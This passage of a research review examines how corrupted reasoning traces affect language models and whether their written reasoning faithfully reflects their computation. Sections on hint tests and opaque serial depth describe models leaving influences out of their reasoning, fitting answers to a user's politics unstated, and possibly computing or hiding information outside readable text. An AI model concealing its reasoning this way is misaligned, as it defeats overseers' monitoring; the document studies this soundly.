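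Older and smaller models, such as LLaMA2-7B and LLaMA3.2-1B, still gained from demonstrations. But even valid demonstrations can harm models trained to write long reasoning before they answer. In *From Harm to Help*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) gave such models high-quality reasoning traces for problems similar to the test problem. On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, one demonstration lowered accuracy by roughly 6 to 16 points, and three lowered it by up to 35. The models often treated the two problems as the same and copied steps that did not apply.

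Chung and colleagues got a better result from models of the same kind. Qwen3-14B's geometry score rose from 66.18% with 16 demonstrations to 73.07% with 128. The choice of demonstrations may explain the difference, because they also found that on reasoning tasks the demonstrations most similar to the test question did worse than unselected ones. So some recent models can still learn from demonstrations, but a few standard examples are no longer a good test of whether valid reasoning matters.

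### Fine-tuning on damaged traces

Wrong reasoning might do more harm in training than in a prompt, because training changes the model itself. Supervised fine-tuning gives the model a problem followed by a reasoning trace and adjusts the model to make each next word of the trace more probable.

Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 4,618 long reasoning traces written by another model, QwQ-32B-Preview. The traces include false starts, checks and changes of approach, followed by a tidy solution. They damaged the traces in various ways, trained a new copy of the model on each version, and averaged each copy's scores on four mathematics tests.

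The paper gives the untrained model's average as 56.7, but the model's four scores (84.8, 16.7, 67.5 and 47.6) average 54.2, the figure used elsewhere in the paper. The table shows the share of the gain kept, using each average as the baseline. The last column is calculated from the individual test scores.

| Training traces | Average score | Gain kept (baseline 56.7) | Gain kept (baseline 54.2) |
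|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 66.3 | 100% | 100% |
| Wrong final answers | 63.1 | 67% | 73% |
| 50% of digits randomized | 64.2 | 78% | 83% |
| 70% of digits randomized | 62.0 | 55% | 64% |
| All digits randomized | 2.7 | far below 0 | far below 0 |
| 33% of steps shuffled | 62.3 | 58% | 67% |
| 67% of steps shuffled | 57.2 | 5% | 25% |
| 67% of steps taken from other problems | 52.0 | −49% | −18% |

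Li and colleagues summed this up in their subtitle, "Structure, not content, is what matters!" Training on wrong answers and digits did little harm, while heavy shuffling of the reasoning steps removed most of the gain from training. With 67% of the steps shuffled, the trained model kept 86% of the performance it reached with unshuffled steps, but the untrained model already had 82% of that performance.

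Some of these differences are too small to mean much. The 2024 AIME has only 30 problems, so the 3.3-point drop that Li and colleagues reported on it after randomizing half of the digits amounts to one problem. AIME also accounts for most of the 3.2-point difference in average score between training on correct traces and training on wrong-answer traces. The model solved 12 AIME problems after training on correct traces and 9 after training on wrong-answer ones. The shuffling result is more secure, because the model trained with 67% of the steps shuffled did no better than the untrained one on the two larger tests, MATH500 and OlympiadBench.

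The slogan is also stronger than the experiment supports. A trace with a wrong final answer can contain many correct steps, since one error near the end is enough to make the answer wrong. Randomizing every digit changes only the content, yet it destroyed the model's ability to solve problems.

Probability may explain why the collapse was so sudden. If 70% of digits are replaced at random, one replacement in ten is still correct, so the correct digit appears 37% of the time and each wrong digit only 7% of the time. A model that learns to write the most likely digit will still tend to write the correct one. When all the digits are random, each is equally likely, so the model can't learn from them which one is correct.

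Shuffling the steps damages the logic as well as the layout, because steps then refer to results that the trace has not yet reached. Li and colleagues attributed the harm to the loss of logical consistency between steps. The finding is therefore close to what Wang and colleagues called coherence, and it does not mean a model can learn equally well from illogical reasoning. As in the prompting experiment, the model copied the disorder. After training on shuffled traces, it began more than 92% of its responses with a word such as "Wait" or "Alternatively", when there was nothing yet to reconsider. The amount of damage also mattered, and shuffling a third of the steps did about as much harm as randomizing 70% of the digits.

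Correct content was not enough by itself either. When Li and colleagues deleted all the exploratory steps and kept only the tidy solutions, the average fell to 49.5, below the untrained model's.

### Traces in the model's own style

In *Shape of Thought*, Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (December 2025) compared training on wrong-answer traces with training on correct solutions written by people. They fine-tuned Gemma-2-2B on 594 GSM8K solutions of each kind. Its accuracy was 29% after training on the human solutions, 38% on right-answer traces from the larger Gemma-2-27B, and 40% on that model's wrong-answer traces.

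Chandra and colleagues' main explanation is that a model learns more easily from text close to what it would write itself. At the start of training on MATH, Gemma-2-2B's prediction error (its "loss") was 0.86 on the human solutions and 0.58 on the wrong-answer traces. To test the idea, they had Gemma-2-27B paraphrase the human solutions without adding anything. This raised Gemma-2-2B's score on MATH500 from 17% to 20%, and Gemma-2-9B's from 30% to 37%. Chung and colleagues found something similar in prompts, where a model's own rationales, even those that ended in wrong answers, worked better than the dataset's correct ones.

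A wrong answer also does not reliably indicate a poor trace. Chandra and colleagues read ten Gemma-2-27B traces with wrong answers and ten with right answers. Six of the traces with wrong answers had only minor problems, and four of those with right answers were fundamentally flawed. In one of those four, the model counted the same course combinations twice and reached the correct total by luck.

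They also had Gemma-2-27B write solutions that were flawed throughout, with invented formulas and false lemmas. After training on these, Gemma-2-2B scored about 8% on MATH500, compared with 23% after training on right-answer traces and 12% with no training. Its starting loss on the flawed solutions was 0.59, so their style was just as familiar. A familiar style can therefore make up for some mistakes, but not for reasoning that is wrong throughout. Correctness also mattered more in Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. The small model scored 36% after training on right-answer traces and 16% after training on wrong-answer traces.

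### Reinforcement learning after corrupted traces

Developers often follow supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several attempts at each problem and training makes the attempts with correct answers more probable. This stage needs correct answers but no worked solutions. Misra, Vinod and Dai asked in *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* (November 2026) whether reinforcement learning can repair the effects of bad traces used in fine-tuning.

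The researchers used GSM8K and OLMo-2-1B, a model with 1 billion parameters. After studying the model's mistakes, they defined six types of error, such as using the wrong operator, forgetting a step or introducing a number with no basis in the problem. A program put one error into the first or last equation of a correct solution and recalculated everything that followed. In one problem, two-thirds of a class have brown eyes, and half of those students, 6 in total, also have black hair. The correct solution calculates that 6 × 2 = 12 students have brown eyes and that the class has 12 × 3 ÷ 2 = 18 students. The version with a wrong operator changes the last equation to 12 × 3 × 2 = 72.

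Misra and colleagues corrupted between 10% and 100% of the traces used for fine-tuning and counted a problem as solved if either of two attempts was right. Average accuracy after fine-tuning fell from 43.61% with correct traces to 13.80% when all were corrupted. Before fine-tuning, the model already solved 21.99% with a single attempt, so on average training on fully corrupted traces made it worse. The 13.80% also reflects the effect of wrong answers, because in a third of the corrupted versions the reasoning was correct and only the final answer was wrong. These versions did the most harm, while those with wrong reasoning and the right answer did the least.

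Even so, wrong content clearly hurt this model much more than it hurt Li and colleagues' model, probably in part because the errors affected more of each solution. Li and colleagues' wrong-answer traces were long and probably contained plenty of sound work, whereas GSM8K solutions take only a few steps, so an error in the first equation spoils most of what follows. Misra and colleagues did find that errors in the first equation were more harmful than errors in the last. Their errors were also more regular than random digits, so the model could learn them as a method.

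The models' prior knowledge probably matters too. Qwen2.5-32B could already solve most of the MATH500 problems and mainly had to learn to explore and check, while the 1-billion-parameter model was still learning to solve school arithmetic problems. But size can't be the whole explanation, because Chandra and colleagues' 2-billion-parameter model did well when trained on ordinary wrong-answer traces and badly when trained on thoroughly flawed ones. No experiment has yet varied the model's size and the severity of the errors separately.

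Reinforcement learning removed nearly all the damage. Average accuracy afterwards was about 60%, within half a point of the result of training on correct traces, whatever share of the traces had been corrupted. The worst of the 360 corrupted versions ended 1.83 points behind.

Misra and colleagues then replaced the GSM8K solutions with three-line traces that contained a false sum, such as 655 + 115 = 26. Reinforcement learning reached 69.30% after fine-tuning on only eight of these traces, 60.71% after fine-tuning on the full set of correct solutions, and 35.00% with no fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on the eight traces therefore produced a gain 133% as large as fine-tuning on the correct solutions did.

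Misra and colleagues interpret their results to mean that fine-tuning teaches the form of an answer and reinforcement learning teaches the reasoning. The scoring program accepted only answers in a fixed format, and the model without fine-tuning formatted its traces poorly, so some of the improvement from 35.00% may come from better formatting. With 32 attempts per problem instead of two, that model reached 80.1%, and the other starting points added less than 10 points. Eight traces with correct sums led to only 60.93%. False sums did 8 points better for no obvious reason, so some of that difference may be chance. The reinforcement learning also used the correct answers to all 7,473 training problems, which gave the model plenty of opportunity to unlearn what it had learned from the false sums.

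## Whether a model's written reasoning reflects its computation (2023 to 2026)

If a model does well after seeing invalid reasoning, it is tempting to conclude that the reasoning it writes is only decoration. That conclusion runs together three properties of a rationale:

- It is useful if writing it helps the model reach the right answer.
- It is valid if its steps lead logically from the question to the answer.
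- It is faithful if it accurately reports what produced the answer.

A rationale can have one of these properties without the others. If a model picks C because the user hinted at it, then writes a sound argument for C, the rationale is valid but not faithful. If a model writes an incorrect sum and relies on it, the rationale is faithful but not valid.

Altering the demonstrations in a prompt tests what a model needs in its input, but reveals little about how it uses the reasoning it then writes. When Wang and colleagues gave text-davinci-002 invalid demonstrations, it still reached most of its correct answers through valid steps, and it solved far more problems than when it wrote no steps. Its written reasoning was therefore useful and often valid, but whether it reflected the model's computation is a separate question. Researchers have tested this by altering the model's own text or by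 checking what the text leaves out.

### Changing the model's own reasoning

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham, Chen and colleagues altered reasoning that a 175-billion-parameter assistant model had written for eight multiple-choice tasks. In one test they cut the reasoning off after each sentence and asked for an answer. In another they replaced a sentence with a mistaken version and let the model continue. In one question, 30% of a population own a TV and 24% of those own at least four, so 7.2% of the population own at least four. When the inserted mistake changed 24% to 20%, the model calculated 6%, which was not among the choices, and picked 4.67%.

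The effect of cutting the reasoning short varied greatly between tasks. The reasoning changed the answer more than 60% of the time on algebra word problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions. Without reasoning, the model could already answer 82% to 96% of the science questions but only 28% of the algebra problems, so it seems to have relied on the text mainly where it needed to. On a test of logical reasoning, however, the answers depended on the written steps more than they did on any other task except algebra, even though writing out the steps raised accuracy by only one point.

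These tests measure whether a model's answer depends on its written reasoning, which is only part of faithfulness. An answer that changes with the text may still have been influenced by something outside the text. The text could also correctly describe how the model reached its answer even if the answer stays the same when the text changes, since the model may have computed it before writing.

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, ran a similar test on newer and smaller models. They took problems that a model had solved, introduced an error into one step of its reasoning, deleted everything after that step and made the model continue. With Gemma-2-9B, the error led to a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases on GSM8K, 22.3% on MMLU (exam questions from many subjects) and 40.9% on BIG-Bench Hard. Jia and Mu concluded that written reasoning has little effect on the answer in easy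 tasks and more effect as tasks get harder for the model.

The high figures are good evidence that the text matters on hard tasks, but the low figure on GSM8K is weaker evidence that it doesn't matter on easy ones. The model still had the question and its earlier correct steps, and it wrote the remaining steps itself, so it could recover from one bad step and still depend on the rest. Jia and Mu also attributed almost all of the variation to the task and less than 1% to the type of error. That seems too strong, because on the multistep arithmetic problems in BIG-Bench Hard, changed numbers or operators led to wrong answers in 64.5% of cases, while errors in words, such as a false analogy, did so in at most 24.2%.

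### Hints that go unmentioned

Another kind of test checks whether the rationale omits something that influenced the answer. Researchers ask a model the same question with and without a hint, such as a remark that the user favours C. If the hint changes the model's answer to C, a faithful rationale should mention the hint. Yanda Chen and colleagues ran this test in 2025 with six types of hint. Young's *Lie to Me* (2026) reports that they found Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had influenced it 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

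Young used the same six types on 12 open-weight models and found acknowledgment rates from 39.7% to 89.9%. These rates depend on how researchers classify acknowledgments. Three methods applied to the same 10,276 cases gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart, so small differences between models or studies mean little.

Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies*, tested 15 open-weight models in August 2026 with a stricter criterion. The rationale had to state an intention to fit the answer to the user's preference, not just mention the preference. In one scenario, a county board is voting on whether to resettle Afghan refugees, and the model can learn the user's politics from a plain summary or from raw material such as emails and browsing history, supplied either in the user's message or as a tool's output. All 15 models stated the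 intention less often when the information came from a tool, and less often when they had to infer the preference from raw material. The gap between messages and tools ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably close this gap. Some rationales may lack the statement because the model had no such intention, since each question had only two sides and an answer could match the user's preference by coincidence.

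Researchers disagree about whether an omission shows that a rationale is unfaithful. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that a rationale can be incomplete without being unfaithful, since any short text leaves out most of a large computation. They found that in some models, more than half of the rationales that failed the hint test passed other tests of faithfulness. They also found that a hint can change the answer by changing the written steps, even if those steps never mention it. In such cases the model did use its written reasoning, but the text doesn't show why the reasoning took that direction. This is still a serious omission for anyone checking the text for improper influences on the model. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, accordingly recommend continuing to use rationales for monitoring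 but verifying them before treating them as explanations.

### Arithmetic traces that a program can check

Natural-language reasoning is hard to check automatically, so studies of faithfulness rarely establish whether every step is valid. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) used iGSM, a program that generates arithmetic problems along with the exact quantities that each step should use. In one problem, every salt marsh has 21 manatees, and every manatee has 18 of one organ and 21 of another. The question is how many organs each marsh contains. The arithmetic is modulo 23, meaning that numbers return to zero at 23, so a manatee has 18 + 21 = 16 organs and a marsh has 21 × 16 = 14.

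Researchers trained a model with 124 million parameters from scratch on problems with up to 15 operations, using only correct reasoning traces. On problems with 15 operations, 0.5% of its correct answers had invalid traces. On the hardest test problems, which had 23 operations, it answered 58.0% correctly, and 31.6% of those correct answers had invalid traces.

The check counts a trace as invalid if even one step is wrong. Of the 750 invalid traces behind that 31.6%, 352 were too malformed for the checker to read. In 234 others, a step used the wrong quantity but the value came out the same, and in 119 the model later multiplied a wrong value by zero. Such coincidences are common when there are only 23 possible values. Many of these traces were therefore nearly valid, with an error that happened not to affect the answer. More than half of the 750 had no visible fault in form or arithmetic,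 so a reader would have to compare them with the problem to find the error.

Puduppully and colleagues then trained new models on damaged traces. "Swapped" traces came from other problems. "Shuffled" traces had the words and symbols in their first part scrambled and the rest left intact. They also trained a model on answers alone, which is the baseline for the share of gain kept. The gain columns are calculated from the accuracies.

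| Training traces | 1–15 operations | Gain kept | 15 operations | Gain kept | 23 operations | Gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100.0 | 100% | 98.8 | 100% | 58.0 | 100% |
| 10% shuffled | 99.9 | 99% | 98.5 | 100% | 60.1 | 105% |
| 30% shuffled | 98.6 | 89% | 74.9 | 68% | 27.8 | 25% |
| Swapped | 81.7 | −48% | 19.9 | −6% | 17.4 | −1% |
| None | 87.6 | 0% | 24.7 | 0% | 17.7 | 0% |

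The model with swapped traces wrote about the wrong problem every time and got 81.7% of the answers right. The model that wrote no trace (last row) got 87.6%, so the swapped traces kept none of the gain and probably did some harm. Both models solved nearly all the problems with up to four operations, which made up almost half of the test set. At 23 operations, both did little better than a program that always answers zero, which would score about 15%.

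With 10% shuffling, the model kept essentially the whole gain, although none of its traces passed the check. Its small lead at 23 operations is within the variation between training runs. This shows that a trace can be useful without being valid. The content may still matter, because the scrambled part contained the right names and numbers and the rest of the trace was well formed. The 10% setting affected 21% of the text, since whole sentences had to be scrambled. With everything shuffled, accuracy on problems within the training range fell to 66.6%, far below the model with no trace.

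### Search traces from the wrong maze

Swapped traces had a very different effect in an earlier maze study by some of the same researchers. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained models with about 380 million parameters to find a path through a 30-by-30 grid. The traces recorded each step of A*, a standard search algorithm that explores the most promising squares first. A program could therefore check whether a model's trace was a valid search that led to the path the model gave.

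A model trained on paths alone solved 10.0% of mazes of the type used in training. Adding correct traces to the training data raised this to 79.9%, and adding traces from other mazes raised it to 83.3%, a gain 105% as large as the one from correct traces. The model trained on these swapped traces wrote no valid traces itself. Here the no-trace control strengthens the result because it shows that the traces helped. The traces are also very unlikely to have been faithful, since a search through one maze does not describe how the model solved another.

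Nobody has established why irrelevant traces help with mazes and not with iGSM. Valmeekam and colleagues suggest that consistency in the training data matters more than meaning. When they mixed correct and swapped traces, accuracy was lower than with either kind alone. The long traces may also have let the model do more computation, regardless of their content. The swapped traces still came from the same kind of maze, so they may have taught the model something about how such mazes are laid out.

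A second set of models, trained on a more open type of maze, solved 56.2% when trained with correct traces and 89.1% when trained with swapped ones. No model was trained on paths alone, so it is unknown how much of the gain from traces remained after swapping. Reinforcement learning then raised the correct-trace model from 56.2% to 89.1% as well, while its share of valid traces fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. The training rewarded only the solution, and the model evidently improved in ways that did not require a valid search. In the first set of models, though, the share of valid traces stayed at about 98% throughout the same kind of training.

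### The case against reading traces as thoughts

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2026) rely heavily on the maze results in *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* They argue that the text a model writes before its answer has no dependable meaning for a human reader, even if it helps the model. For example, they see no reason to infer a sudden insight when DeepSeek-R1 writes "aha". They also worry about misplaced trust. In a study by members of the group, people who saw a model's reasoning were more likely to accept its answer, whether or not it was right. They would rather have users or separate programs check the solution itself.

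Kambhampati and colleagues claim that users can't count on the text being interpretable, not that it never is. The maze experiments support this, as do the omissions in the hint tests. But the evidence doesn't support dismissing the content altogether. Correct traces were far better than swapped ones on long iGSM problems, and in the training experiments by Li and colleagues, which Kambhampati and colleagues cite in their favour, badly disordered steps removed most of the gain.

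Experiments on small models trained from scratch can show that a useful trace need not be valid, but not how often this happens in large models. The iGSM and maze models were not trained on ordinary language. A large model has learned from human writing what "add the apples" means, so it could be expected to use the words in their usual sense, unlike a model trained only on mismatched traces. Valmeekam and colleagues did get largely similar results when they fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a pretrained model, but they had again trained it to write traces for the wrong maze. Puduppully and colleagues caution against applying their results directly to the most capable models, and neither study measured faithfulness.

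### Whether long reasoning must pass through the text

The design of language models suggests that they sometimes need written reasoning. Most are transformers, which produce each token (a word or part of a word) by passing numbers up through a fixed stack of layers. Results from the top of the stack can return to the bottom only through the token the model writes. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind, argues that any long enough chain of steps that each depend on the one before must therefore pass through the text.

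They define opaque serial depth as the length of the longest computation a model can do between one readable point and the next, counted in simple operations. Operations that run side by side do not add to it. For Gemma 3 27B, they calculated an upper limit of

11,322 + 20 × log₂ *T*

where *T* is the number of tokens. At the model's maximum length this comes to 11,662, and doubling the length of the text adds only 20. If the model fed its internal numbers back into itself for 1,000 steps, without turning them into words, the limit would be about a thousand times higher.

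The iGSM results fit this argument. The model with no trace solved every problem with up to four operations, 58.2% of those with ten and 24.7% of those with fifteen, while the model with correct traces stayed close to 100%. Lanham and colleagues' algebra results also fit. The maze results may be consistent with the argument too, although the models found long paths without writing a relevant search. They may have done so through many short calculations in parallel, which the argument allows.

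Even when a model needs its written reasoning, that reasoning need not be valid or faithful, as the shuffled iGSM traces show. Brown-Cohen and colleagues must assume that tokens are readable. Their reason is that models learn to use words by imitating people, though they accept that heavy reinforcement learning could weaken this. Lanham and colleagues found some support for the assumption in 2023. Rewording their model's reasoning barely changed its accuracy, so the model was probably not hiding information in its choice of words.

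The argument also does not settle how much a model can do without writing out its reasoning. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 97% of GSM1k, a set of 1,205 school problems modelled on GSM8K, without written reasoning, compared with 84% for GPT-5.5. It also estimates that the length of task Astra can complete about half the time, measured by how long a person would take, is between 8 minutes and an hour. That range is very rough, because it depends on adding ten imaginary sets of longer tasks and assuming that Astra would fail them all. Without them, the best estimate was 2.5 hours.

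Meaningless text also helped Astra. Including the numbers from 1 to 500 in the prompt raised its score on competition mathematics from 77% to about 89%. Neither Wei and colleagues nor Lanham and colleagues had found such a benefit when they replaced their models' reasoning with dots. Their negative results therefore can't rule out hidden computation in newer models.

OpenAI's Astra reportedly runs some of its layers more than once before writing each token (Fortune, *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture*, 2026). Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has said that the depth of its computation is still within a factor of two of GPT-4's. But *Recurrent KV cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth* (2026) estimates that, without written reasoning, Astra can do tasks about seven times as long as GPT-4 can, and concludes that depth is a poor guide to hidden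 reasoning. Sebastian Raschka points out that reusing layers does not in itself suppress written reasoning, and that a larger model would also need less of it.

Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, found that opaque serial depth has grown slowly across open-weight models, but that designs which pass internal numbers from one token to the next could raise it sharply. They recommend that developers report it alongside direct tests of what readers can learn from the text. For now, a model's need to write out steps gives some assurance that the text reflects its computation, but only on problems it can't solve without writing. Astra can now solve most school arithmetic without writing out the steps.
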